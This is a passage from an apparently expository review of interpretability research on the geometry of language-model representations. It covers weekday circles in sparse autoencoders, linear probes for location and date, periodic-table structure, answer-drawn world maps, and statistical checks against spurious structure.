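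Engels and colleagues found the circles by eye in plots of roughly half the clusters, then checked that the scores ranked them highly. The circles were usually clearest in the second and third principal components, because the first one measured how strongly the features were active. Anyone who plotted only the first two components could have missed them.

Mistral 7B's dictionary of 65,536 features was too large for the same clustering method, so Engels and colleagues linked each feature to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5 and treated each connected group as a cluster. They inspected about 2,000 of the roughly 2,700 clusters and found the weekday and month circles again. This time "weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. The circles are unlikely to be a quirk of one dictionary, since they reappeared in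 a second model with a different clustering algorithm.

Engels and colleagues found no other clearly irreducible features in Mistral 7B. They suggest that their clustering may have been too weak, that most multi-dimensional features may need more than two dimensions, that they may have failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters, or that there may be few such features. Years are arranged in a circle even though they don't repeat as weekdays do, so a circular arrangement does not by itself mean that the concept is cyclical.

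### Parallelograms, lobes and a power law

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for structure in the dictionary as a whole. They used public sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, and described structure at three scales, the "atoms", the "brain" and the "galaxy". The strength of the evidence varies greatly between the three.

At the smallest scale, they looked for parallelograms like the one formed by man, woman, king and queen. They computed the difference between every pair of vectors and grouped the differences with k-means, so that each group would stand for one relation, such as country to capital. Their search of the dictionary features "found mostly noise". They then tried the model's own vectors for pairs of words with known relations, but most candidates were still far from being parallelograms. Much of the variation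 in the differences came from word length, which separated "Switzerland" from countries with shorter names.

They removed such distractions with linear discriminant analysis, which takes labelled groups and finds the directions along which the groups differ most compared with the spread inside each group. The parallelograms became much clearer. But this is weak evidence of structure, because the labels already identify which pairs share a relation and the method is designed to make labelled groups look tight. A convincing test would fit the directions on some pairs of words and measure the parallelograms on others. The abstract describes "crystals" in the universe of concepts found by sparse autoencoders, but the clear examples come from the model's own vectors after this supervised step.

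The claim about the "brain" rests on much better evidence. Li and colleagues asked whether features that are active in the same texts also point in similar directions. They took an autoencoder with about 16,000 features at layer 12, ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which features were active in each block of 256 tokens. For each pair of features they computed the phi coefficient, which is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

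φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(n₁•n₀•n•₁n•₀).

Here n₁₁ counts the blocks in which both features are active, n₀₀ those with neither, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ those with only one. The terms with dots are totals for one feature, regardless of the other. If two features are each active in 20 of 100 blocks, and both are active in 15, then φ = (15 × 75 − 5 × 5) / √(20 × 80 × 20 × 80) = 0.69.

Clustering the features by these values, without using their directions, gave groups called lobes. With two lobes, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. The lobes also occupied different areas of a t-SNE plot, which would be weak evidence on its own.

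Li and colleagues therefore ran two tests in the original space. First, they reclustered the features by direction. The new clusters' agreement with the lobes was 954 standard deviations above the agreement with shuffled labels. Second, they trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. On features held back from training, its score was 74 standard deviations above the score from the same test with random directions.

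These numbers rule out chance, but they don't measure the size of the effect, because with thousands of features even a weak relationship is many standard deviations from chance. The null hypothesis, that a feature's direction is unrelated to the texts in which the feature is active, is also easy to reject, since it would be surprising for features learned from those texts. The code and mathematics lobe, at least, appeared with all five measures of co-occurrence tested.

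The "galaxy" result concerns the overall shape of the cloud of features. Li and colleagues computed the variance along each principal component and found that it fell roughly as a power of the component's rank. The exponent, fitted to the top 100 components, was −0.47 at layer 12, −0.24 at layer 0 and −0.25 at layer 24. On the fitted line, the 100th component has about 11% of the first one's variance at layer 12 and about 33% at layer 0. The variance is therefore concentrated in fewer directions at the middle layer.

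The cloud is clearly not a featureless ball, as most people would have expected, since the vectors inside language models were already known to be anisotropic. A roughly straight line through 100 values is also limited evidence for a power law over other kinds of decay. Li and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may compress information, but they leave the cause open. Their related claim that features cluster most in the middle layers is harder to accept, because they report lower "clustering entropy" there, and by their definition this quantity should rise when clustering is stronger.

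### When a curve breaks into fragments

Searching a dictionary for groups of similar features can miss a real circle. Suppose features are spaced evenly around a circle. With twelve features, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.87, so the cut-off of 0.5 used for Mistral 7B keeps them connected. With five, the similarity is 0.31, and the same cut-off leaves all five isolated.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in general in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. In the ideal case, which they call capture, a small fixed group of features spans the whole curve, and their strengths vary smoothly along it. Otherwise the features may tile the curve, each responding only to a stretch of it, as a "Tuesday" feature would. Tiling can split a curve into parts that look unrelated. It can also lead to what they call dilution, in which many redundant features, some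 narrow and others broad, are active at every point.

Bhalla and colleagues tested when each outcome occurs by building artificial data from known curves and surfaces in 128 dimensions and varying how many features the autoencoder could use at once. With very few features, the shapes shattered. Capture was best at around four, and higher numbers led to dilution. In a real language model, nobody knows the right number in advance, and it probably differs from concept to concept. When they tested actual models, they mostly found the diluted mixture.

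An autoencoder can therefore rebuild vectors accurately without its dictionary revealing the curve they lie on. Bhalla and colleagues think this also explains some common complaints about sparse autoencoders. Two training runs may learn different dictionaries because there are many equally good ways to tile the same curve. Strengthening a single feature may have unreliable effects because it pushes the vector off the curve.

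To address this, they group features by when they are active, regardless of their directions. They record each feature as on or off for every input and fit an Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets. The model assigns each pair of features a positive number if they tend to be active together and a negative one if they tend to exclude each other. Strong values of either sign suggest that two features belong to the same shape, since "Monday" and "Thursday" may be related precisely because they are rarely active at once. On the artificial data, the groups matched the true shapes without labels. In a language model, the method recovered shapes already known from labelled examples and found possible new ones. They consider such regrouping unreliable because some features respond to several concepts, but call it the best option until better dictionaries exist.

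Other researchers have replaced the dictionary. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the activation space into local regions, each with a few directions, so that a series of short, nearly straight pieces can approximate a curve. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) splits the space into several subspaces, any of which could hold a whole circle. Both avoid forcing every concept onto a single line, though someone still has to work out what each region or subspace represents.

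Another option is to guess the shape. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) takes labelled items and several candidate shapes, such as a line or a circle, and compares how well the vectors can be projected onto each. It calculates the error, called stress, by cross-validation on held-out items. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the stress rose sharply in all three of the small models they tested, so the method does not impose the requested shape on any data. However, it can only find shapes that someone has proposed.

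## Testing for a known map with linear probes

An analyst who suspects that a model has arranged cities as on a map can test for that map directly, rather than search for an unknown shape, because the cities' coordinates are already known. The analyst records a vector for each place and trains a linear probe to predict the coordinates from the vectors. Most later studies follow *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023). High scores are easy to get, and their meaning depends largely on which places the analyst holds out for the test.

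### Ridge regression

Suppose there are n places and each vector has d coordinates. The vectors form the rows of a matrix A, and the latitudes and longitudes form the two columns of a matrix Y. The probe is a matrix W with d rows and two columns, and its predictions are AW. Ordinary regression chooses the W with the smallest squared error. If there are fewer places than coordinates, infinitely many choices of W usually fit the data perfectly, and most of them are useless for new places. Ridge regression avoids this by adding a penalty on large weights:

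Ŵ = argmin ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

Here ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a positive constant. Adding λI guarantees that the inverse exists, so there is exactly one solution.

The penalty shrinks the probe's weights much more along some directions than others. If s is the sum of the squared positions of the places along a principal component, ridge regression multiplies the weight from ordinary regression for that component by s/(s + λ). With λ = 10, a component with s = 90 keeps 90% of its weight, and a component with s = 1 keeps 9%. The probe therefore relies mainly on directions in which the places differ a lot, rather than those in which they differ little, where ordinary regression tends to fit noise.

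Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each training item from a fit to all the others and keeps the λ with the smallest total error. The test items must not be used to choose λ.

### Places and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark built three datasets of places and three of dates. They filtered out obscure entries. For example, they kept places around the world only if they had at least 5,000 Wikipedia page views over three years. They ran each name through Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and recorded the residual stream at the name's last token in every layer. They also rewrote names like "Dallas County, Iowa" as "Iowa's Dallas County", so that the last token would not be the name of a state.

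The table gives R² on held-out names for vectors taken 60% of the way through the layers.

| Dataset | Names | 7B, linear probe | 70B, linear probe | 70B, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
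| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The scores rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models did better on every dataset. Six smaller Pythia models did much worse than Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Pythia was trained on much less text, 300 billion tokens compared with 2 trillion.

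The nonlinear probe was a small neural network with 256 hidden neurons. If the model stored latitude in a way that a weighted sum can't recover, this probe should have predicted latitude much better than the linear probe, but for the 70B model its largest gain was 0.015. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that space and time are represented linearly, or are "at the very least" linearly decodable. The weaker wording is safer, since a weighted sum can also recover latitude from features that are not about latitude.

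Adding a prompt before the names that asked for latitude and longitude made little or no difference to the probes' scores, and neither did mentioning that a place was in the US. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores by a surprising amount, and writing the name in capitals lowered them somewhat less. The only change that clearly helped was adding a full stop to each headline and probing the full stop, which suggests that the model gathers information about a sentence there. The model therefore seems to represent a place's location whether or not the prompt asks for it, though the text before the name can interfere.

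A probe for the 70B model has 8,192 weights for each coordinate, so it could easily memorise its training examples. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes on only the largest principal components, with 100 to 1,000 times fewer weights. As they added components, the predictions ranked the places correctly well before they matched the true values. They conclude that location accounts for enough variance to appear in the top dozen or so components, and that the remaining weights mostly convert the model's own coordinates into degrees or years.

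### Which places to hold back

A random split leaves towns from the same countries in both the training set and the test set. Suppose that a model represents only which country a town is in, with one direction per country. A linear probe can learn each country's average latitude from the training labels and use it as the weight on that country's direction. In an invented example, one country has towns at latitudes 44, 46 and 48, and another has towns at 0, 2 and 4. The probe predicts 46 for every town in the first country and 2 for every town in the second. It gets an R² of 0.99, although it can't distinguish northern from southern towns within a country. The probe would then have learned the map from the labels rather than found it in the model.

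Gurnee and Tegmark raise this objection and test it by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training data. If the vectors contained only country membership and Peru were left out, the direction for Peru would not appear in that data. The penalty would then set that direction's weight to zero, and the probe would place every Peruvian town at the average position of the training set.

They score this test by proximity error. For Lima, this is the share of all places that the probe puts closer to Lima's true location than it puts Lima itself. Guessing gives 0.5 on average. They chose this measure because an error of 500 km matters much more on the crowded East Coast of the US than in Siberia. For the 70B model, the average errors were:

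| Dataset | Group held out | Group in the training set | Group left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error more than doubles for countries left out of the training data but stays far below 0.5, so country membership can't fully explain the probe's accuracy. The New York result is much weaker. In the 7B model, the error for a missing borough is 0.473, which is close to guessing. The results are strongest for dates, but dates are also the easiest case, because most missing centuries have a century on either side in the training data and the probe only has to interpolate.

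Larger models were hardly better on regions missing from the probe's training set. Between the 7B and the 70B model, the error for US places fell from 0.144 to 0.121 when their state was in the training set, but only from 0.192 to 0.188 when it was not. For missing countries, it fell from 0.170 to 0.164. By this measure, a larger model mostly adds detail within the regions used to train the probe.

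The probes placed countries left out of their training data in roughly the right direction but not at the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this "weak evidence" that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They add that the result doesn't rule out a hierarchy of yes-or-no features that cross national borders. For example, a feature for the Andes would make the probe place Peru closer to Ecuador and Bolivia even if the model had no map.

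Gurnee and Tegmark did not run the harder test of leaving out a whole continent. With no South American places in the training set, the probe could not learn to use a feature for the Andes. It could place Lima correctly only if the directions it had learned from the other continents also held in South America, so success would be strong evidence of a single map. Failure would be harder to interpret. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the model stores positions as mixtures of nearby reference points at several scales. If so, the probe would fail because it had not learned to use the South American reference points, even though the model could place Lima well.

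Splits can also leak when related items fall on both sides. Gurnee and Tegmark kept all the works of one author or artist on the same side, because otherwise the probe could learn roughly when Stephen King was writing and use that to date his other books. They did the same with all the buildings of a New York complex. They also tested probes on types of item left out of training. When a probe was trained without places of a given type, such as natural landmarks, its error on them rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, which suggests that the different types share directions. For songs, films and books, the error rose from 0.159 to 0.271, but the ranking by date remained good, so the probe was probably getting the average date of the missing type wrong.

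### Neurons, and the claim about world models

The analyst constructs a probe's direction, so Gurnee and Tegmark checked whether a similar direction appears in the model's own weights. They searched for neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe. Projecting the vectors onto the weights of some of these neurons predicted location or date fairly well for every type of item. For one neuron in the 7B model, the projections had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books, although its weights were trained only to predict the next token.

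They also changed a few neurons and watched the output. Fixing one neuron at different values changed the decade the model gave for a famous song, film and book. Setting one "space neuron" to zero raised the loss most in sentences that end just before a climate code, and in the worst case it cut the probability of the correct code to about an eighth. Zeroing another had its largest effect where the next word was "Europe", as in a description of Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. These examples are suggestive, but they come from lists of only the ten worst cases for each neuron. For the two time neurons, most of the affected tokens were parts of titles, not dates.

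Gurnee and Tegmark conclude in their abstract that language models have the "basic ingredients of a world model". In this debate, a world model is an internal model of whatever produced the training text, as opposed to a large collection of correlations. Gurnee and Tegmark say that static coordinates are not a causal model of how the world changes, and that they only conjecture that the language model uses these coordinates as part of one. Their evidence supports the claim that location and date can be decoded linearly, and that the decoding partly extends to unseen regions.

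*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) studied scenes described in a prompt, such as a cup above a table, rather than known places. In a three-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model, linear probes identified the spatial relation almost perfectly. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the prompt contains the words "above" and "left".

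They also tested whether the vector for "above and left" is the sum of the vectors for "above" and "left". The angle between the vector for a combined relation and the sum of its parts averaged 6 degrees when the vectors were reduced to a few principal components, but 67 degrees in the full space. So the vectors for relations approximately add within a small part of the space, while most of each vector encodes something else.

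### Comparing distances

An analyst can also compare the model with a map without training a probe, by checking whether both rank the pairs of items by distance in the same order, as Abdou and colleagues did for colours. The analyst puts each set of distances into a representational dissimilarity matrix, a table with an entry for every pair. For Lisbon, Madrid and Paris, the real-world matrix contains about 500 km (Lisbon to Madrid), 1,050 km (Madrid to Paris) and 1,450 km (Lisbon to Paris). The model's matrix contains the distances between the three cities' vectors.

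Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, applied it to 100 countries in two small models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. For each country, they compared the ranking of the others by real distance with the ranking by distance in the model, using Kendall's τ:

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

For France, the pair Spain and Japan is concordant if the model also puts Spain closer. The average τ was between 0.20 and 0.21 for all three ways of measuring distance between vectors. A τ of 0.2 means that 60% of pairs are in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. Chen and colleagues report that τ was statistically significant for 5 of 20 countries and say that the findings are "not highly robust or conclusive", but in their introduction they describe a "high correlation" for DeBERTa.

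Probes on the same models recovered recognisable maps. The same gap between probes and distance comparisons appeared with colours, again because only a probe can filter out directions unrelated to the property. A distance comparison has no weights to fit, so it can't overfit, which makes a high score more convincing than the same success from a probe. A low score shows only that location doesn't dominate the distances.

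The probes also call for caution. Chen and colleagues added the district to distinguish cities with the same name, as in "London, Ontario". They then used ordinary ten-fold cross-validation, which allows cities from the same district to appear in both the training and test data.

### A flat map or a globe

Latitude and longitude are awkward targets for regression, because longitude jumps from 180° to −180° in the middle of the Pacific. If a town is at 179° E and the probe predicts 179° W, the prediction is off by 2 degrees, but the squared error is calculated from a difference of 358. Squared error also counts a degree of longitude the same everywhere, though it spans about 111 km at the equator and half that at 60° latitude.

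Chen and colleagues therefore also trained probes to minimise the distance along the Earth's surface between predicted and true locations. For GPT-Neo, these probes separated countries much better than those trained on squared error, which had mixed up Chinese and Japanese cities. Nonlinear probes consistently beat linear ones in these models, especially in GPT-Neo, so Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that linear probes are about as good as nonlinear ones may not hold for smaller models or other measures of error.

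Another solution is to change the target. *There is a globe in your LLM*, a follow-up to Gurnee and Tegmark's study, trains linear probes to predict a landmark's position in three dimensions. For latitude φ and longitude λ (here an angle, not the ridge penalty), the position on a globe of radius 1 is

(x, y, z) = (cos φ cos λ, cos φ sin λ, sin φ).

Unlike longitude, a globe's three-dimensional coordinates don't jump at the date line. A probe can't show whether a model uses a globe, although the post presents it as a way to find out, because a probe can recover both a flat map and a globe from vectors that contain enough regional features. The globe is still the better target when the items surround the observer, as stars do.

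### The periodic table

The periodic table is a well-known map of the elements. Atomic number increases along each row (period), and chemically similar elements share a column (group).

Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, collected 3.3 million scientific abstracts and trained static 200-dimensional skip-gram word vectors on the 1.5 million about inorganic materials. A t-SNE plot of the vectors for 100 element names placed chemically similar elements together. The alkali metals, alkaline earth metals, transition metals and noble gases appeared in that order from top left to bottom right, and atomic number generally rose along the other diagonal.

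This resemblance appears in a t-SNE plot, where the long-range layout is unreliable. Their second test is more informative. They trained a simple neural network to predict a compound's formation energy, the energy gained or lost when it forms from its elements, from the vectors of those elements. The average error across about 10,000 compounds was 0.056 electronvolts per atom. Earlier studies had reported errors of 0.1 with features designed by hand and 0.15 with features learned from more than 60,000 crystal structures.

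The word vectors clearly contain useful chemistry, but the training and test sets were again split at random. Every element appears in many compounds, so the network could learn an element's behaviour from compounds in the training set and apply it to those in the test set. Predicting compounds of an element missing from the training set would test whether that element's position in the space is informative.

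In *Do Llamas understand the periodic table?*, Lei and Cooper (2025) came closer to such a test with language models. They used the first 50 elements, because the smallest model sometimes got facts about heavier ones wrong. For each property, they wrote 11 prompts for the models to continue, such as "The atomic number of Al is", and 11 questions, and recorded the residual stream at the last token.

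Linear probes predicted atomic number, group and other properties well from the middle layers. But their accuracy in classifying the exact group was only about 60% in the middle layers, compared with nearly 100% at the end of the network, and most of the errors were near misses. The middle layers thus seem to hold approximate positions, which the later layers make more precise. These scores come from five-fold cross-validation, which tests the map only if all the prompts about an element are in the same fold. Otherwise, the probe is trained and tested on different sentences about the same element.

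Lei and Cooper's main experiment does leave out elements. It starts from a guess about the shape, such as a spiral on which an element with atomic number r in group g lies at

(r cos θ, r sin θ, r), with θ = 2πg/18.

Magnesium (r = 12, g = 2) is at (9.2, 7.7, 12) and calcium (r = 20, g = 2) at (15.3, 12.9, 20). They have the same angle because they share a group, and calcium is further up and further out.

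For each of the 50 elements, Lei and Cooper reduced the vectors of the other 49 to 30 principal components and fitted a linear map from these to the spiral. They then inverted the map to predict the missing element's vector from its position on the spiral. They inserted this vector into layer 20 of Llama-3.1-70B, at the last word of "In the periodic table, the atomic number of element", and checked which number the model produced.

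They repeated this for other shapes and several controls. The full scores are in their preprint, *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs* (2025). A selection:

| Shape | Answers within 2 of the true number | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Line (atomic number only) | 38% | 0.89 |
| Grid of atomic number, group and period | 48% | 0.81 |
| Spiral of constant width | 70% | 0.76 |
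| Widening spiral | 72% | 0.82 |
| Spiral of constant width, angles shuffled | 20% | 0.64 |
| Line, atomic numbers shuffled | 10% | 0.01 |
| Widening spiral, prompts about plain numbers | 48% | −0.49 |

Random guesses between 1 and 50 would be within 2 of the true number about 10% of the time. The drop from 70% to 20% when the angles are shuffled is good evidence that the vectors encode an element's group as well as its atomic number, even though the model was prompted only for the number. The grid and the spirals both have three coordinates, so the number of coordinates alone doesn't explain the spirals' advantage.

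The evidence for a spiral in particular is weaker. The line has the best R². Lei and Cooper prefer the other score because the model's vectors for numbers are reliably close only when the numbers are close, which makes the size of a large error hard to interpret. That argument is reasonable, but the conclusion then depends on the choice of score. Another repeating shape, which uses the period instead of the atomic number, reached 60%, only five elements fewer than the spiral of constant width. The control with plain numbers, which the paper describes as poor, did as well as the grid did with elements. The results suggest that Llama-3.1-70B represents the elements in a way that reflects both their order and their groups, and that a spiral is one good description of it.

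*Element2Vec* (2025) also reports periodic trends in vectors that a language model produces from the elements' Wikipedia pages. Those pages state each element's atomic number and group, so the result is weak evidence of unintended structure.

### Maps drawn from answers

Probing requires access to a model's vectors, which companies rarely give for their best models. *How does a blind model see the Earth?* (2025), a LessWrong forum post by the user henry, draws maps using only a model's answers. It asks the model about points all over the globe, usually 2 degrees apart, with about 16,000 separate questions per map. The prompt, which Willison (2025) quotes in a blog post of the same title, allows only the answers "Land" and "Water".

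Each pixel's brightness is the probability of "Land" divided by the combined probability of "Land" and "Water". If the model gives "Land" 0.6 and "Water" 0.2, the brightness is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. When a company didn't provide probabilities, henry generally asked the model four times and used the share of "Land" answers, which allows only five shades.

The smallest Qwen 2.5 model, with 500 million parameters, output "Land" for every location. The map from a model three times as large had land in the north-east and water in the south-west. At 7 billion parameters, the map had smooth blobs roughly where the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania should be, and maps from larger models had recognisable continents. GPT-4.1's map was so good that henry suspected its training data included synthetic geographical data, while the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano produced a poor map.

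Several commenters objected that the models could simply have read tables of coordinates, which are common online. henry replied that a model that had memorised places should show spikes of land around cities, where most of the coordinates in its training text would be, whereas the smooth blobs on the maps suggest some notion of distance and of continents. This is a good argument against pure memorisation. But nearby coordinates are also similar numbers, so a model that roughly interpolates between the numbers it has seen would produce smooth blobs too. One of the Qwen maps has a cross-shaped artefact at points where the latitude and longitude are the same number, which has nothing to do with geography.

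Answers also depend on more than geographical knowledge. A version of Qwen 2.5 trained further for programming drew a much worse map than the ordinary version. One commenter noted that people who can draw the world from memory would struggle to say what lies at a given latitude and longitude. Another gave GPT-5 the what3words address of a place in Westminster, which identifies the spot by three words, and the model concluded that the place was probably in the sea.

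The advantage of answer maps over probes is that they aren't fitted to the true coordinates, so their shape can't come from the labels. But they test only whether a model can get from coordinates to land or water. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes go from names to coordinates, and a model may be good at one task and bad at the other. A good answer map is therefore evidence of what a model can report, but the arrangement of its vectors needs a separate test.

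## Ruling out chance and patterns made by the method

Random numbers can produce a convincing map, circle or set of right angles if an analyst fits enough coordinates, tries enough options or carelessly projects the data into fewer dimensions. These sources of false structure show different signs and need different tests.

### Too many coordinates

A probe's score on the items used to fit it rises with the number of coordinates, whatever those coordinates contain. For ordinary regression with n items and p random predictors, the expected R² on the fitted items is

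p/(n − 1).

With 188 items and 8 random components, the expected R² is 8/187 = 0.04. With 128 components it is 0.68, which many readers would mistake for real structure, and with 187 the fit is perfect.

Overfitting appears as a gap between the scores on fitted items and on new ones. If the predictors are normally distributed, the average R² on new items is about −0.05 with 8 random components and −2.2 with 128, much worse than guessing the mean. Testing on held-out items therefore reveals the overfitting, provided the analyst also chooses the number of components without using those items. Ridge regression reduces overfitting, but its score on the fitted items is still too high.

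### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A held-out score can still be high by luck, especially with few items. A permutation null shows how high. The analyst shuffles the labels, repeats the whole procedure and records the score, then does this many times. The p-value is

(1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (1 + number of shuffles).

If 4 of 999 shuffles match or beat the real score, p = 5/1000 = 0.005. Each shuffle has to repeat every choice that depended on the labels, such as the ridge penalty or the best layer. Otherwise, those choices raise only the real score.

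A small p-value rules out only the kind of chance that the shuffle imitates. In the earlier example, the model represents only which country a town is in, yet the probe had an R² of 0.99. Shuffling latitudes among all the towns would greatly lower that score and give a tiny p-value. Shuffling them only within each country leaves the country averages unchanged, so the shuffled scores would be just as high as the real one. The second shuffle is the right test of whether the model represents where towns are within a country.

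A probe can also do well by memorising words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a control for this, in which each word gets a random label and keeps it in every sentence. A probe that has memorised the words will do well on this control task, even on held-out sentences, if the same words occur in training. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes for parts of speech were not selective on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. The same control would show whether Lei and Cooper's probes had only memorised a number for each chemical element.

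### Many looks

If an analyst compares the vectors in each of 80 layers with 20 candidate maps and counts every p-value below 0.05 as a success, chance alone will produce about 80 successes in the 1,600 tests. Neighbouring layers have similar vectors, so false successes will tend to occur in consecutive layers. A map that matches ten consecutive layers is therefore much weaker evidence than ten independent findings.

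The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/1600, or about 0.00003. A permutation test needs at least 31,999 shuffles to reach a p-value that low. A better method here is to run all 1,600 comparisons on each set of shuffled labels, keep only the best score from each set, and compare the best real score with those. This accounts for the similarity between layers, and 999 shuffles are enough.

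Neither correction covers choices that the analyst has forgotten or never counted. Trying three prompts, two ways of averaging tokens, and vectors with and without whitening multiplies the number of tests by 12. The safest remedy is to fix the layer, the map and the score in advance. An analyst who is still exploring can instead search with half of the items and test only the best candidate, once, on the other half. Finding the same structure in another model also helps. Engels and colleagues, for example, found weekday and month circles in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

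### Right angles and equal distances

People's intuitions about angles and distances come from three dimensions, where almost any angle is common. In the thousands of dimensions of a language model, two random directions are nearly always almost perpendicular. Their cosine similarity averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d in d dimensions. Distances between random points also become nearly equal. The table is for random points whose coordinates are independent and normally distributed.

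| Dimensions | Standard deviation of the cosine | Range of 95% of angles | Standard deviation of distances, relative to their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 18° to 162° | 42% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 79° to 101° | 7% |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 88° to 92° | 1% |

In 4,096 dimensions, we would expect two unrelated concepts to be at about a right angle, so even a small similarity can be informative. Among 50,000 random vectors, the closest to a given vector would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.07, so a similarity of 0.2 would be far outside the range expected by chance.

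These figures are too strict for real embeddings, which vary mainly along a limited number of directions. If the vectors effectively vary in 100 dimensions, similarities of 0.2 are unremarkable. The analyst should measure the spread of similarities between random pairs of real words, after the same centring or whitening as in the main analysis. The same concentration of distances helps explain the thin shells around GPT-J's centroid, discussed in a later section.

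### Waves, horseshoes and islands

Principal component analysis can produce a smooth curve from a sequence that has no curve built into it. Suppose the vectors for the years 1900 to 1999 form a random walk, so that each year's vector is the previous year's plus a small random step in 4,096 dimensions. Although this process contains no circle or wave, the first component will hold about 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. Plotted against the year, the first is roughly half a cosine wave, the second a whole wave and the third a wave and a half. Because cos 2t = 2cos²t − 1, plotting the second component against the first arranges the years along a parabolic arch.

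The order of the years along the arch is real, since neighbouring years do have similar vectors. The bend is not a further finding, because such arches arise when similarity falls off with distance along a line. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) found one in the voting records of US representatives and explained the effect mathematically in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*. The next section derives the corresponding waves for words.

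Other fields have made the same mistake. Geneticists had interpreted waves in the principal components of human genetic data as traces of ancient migrations. In *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation*, Novembre and Stephens (2008) showed that similar waves appear in simulations where people mix only with their neighbours and no great migration takes place. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, Shinn (2023) described the same effect in data that are smooth over time.

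One can tell an arch from a circle by measuring the distance between the first and last points using all the dimensions. In a real cycle, such as the months, December is close to January, whereas in a random walk through the years of the twentieth century, 1900 and 1999 are typically about as far apart as any two years get. Running the same analysis on random walks with the same number of points also helps, because it shows how impressive the artefact can look. The circle that Engels and colleagues found for the years of the twentieth century might be partly such an artefact.

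t-SNE and UMAP create islands instead of waves. Chari and Pachter (2023) gave a memorable demonstration of how unreliable such maps are in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*. They wrote a program that arranges cells in any shape the user likes, including an elephant, and found that by several measures the result distorted the data no more than the standard maps did. Even if two clusters survive a new random start, the analyst should check that the gap between them also exists in the original space.

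### A dispute over right angles

Most of these problems arise in a dispute over how language models represent hierarchies such as dog, mammal and animal. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) argued that the hierarchy appears as right angles in the unembedding table, which the model uses to compute token scores.

Park and colleagues start from the premise that adding a vector for "animal" to the model's final vector should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between "dog" and "eagle", because those odds concern the kind of animal. The addition changes each word's score by the dot product of the "animal" vector and that word's unembedding vector. The odds stay the same only if both scores change equally, so every animal word must have the same dot product with "animal". Park and colleagues prove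 from this that the step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to "animal". In an invented example, animal could be (2, 0, 0), mammal (2, 1, 0) and bird (2, 0, 1). The steps from animal to mammal, (0, 1, 0), and from animal to bird, (0, 0, 1), are both perpendicular to animal.

They also represent a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, as a polytope with one corner for each. For natural sets of alternatives, they predict a simplex, which is a triangle for three items, a tetrahedron for four and so on.

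To test this, they took 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a database that orders English words from general to specific. They whitened the unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B, a small open model with 2,048 dimensions and 256,000 tokens, and estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words. They used a variant of linear discriminant analysis that finds a direction along which the concept's words have nearly the same value. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members of the concept and 0 for other words, the held-out 30% averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, the held-out words also averaged about 0. This is good evidence that Gemma's vectors encode the categories.

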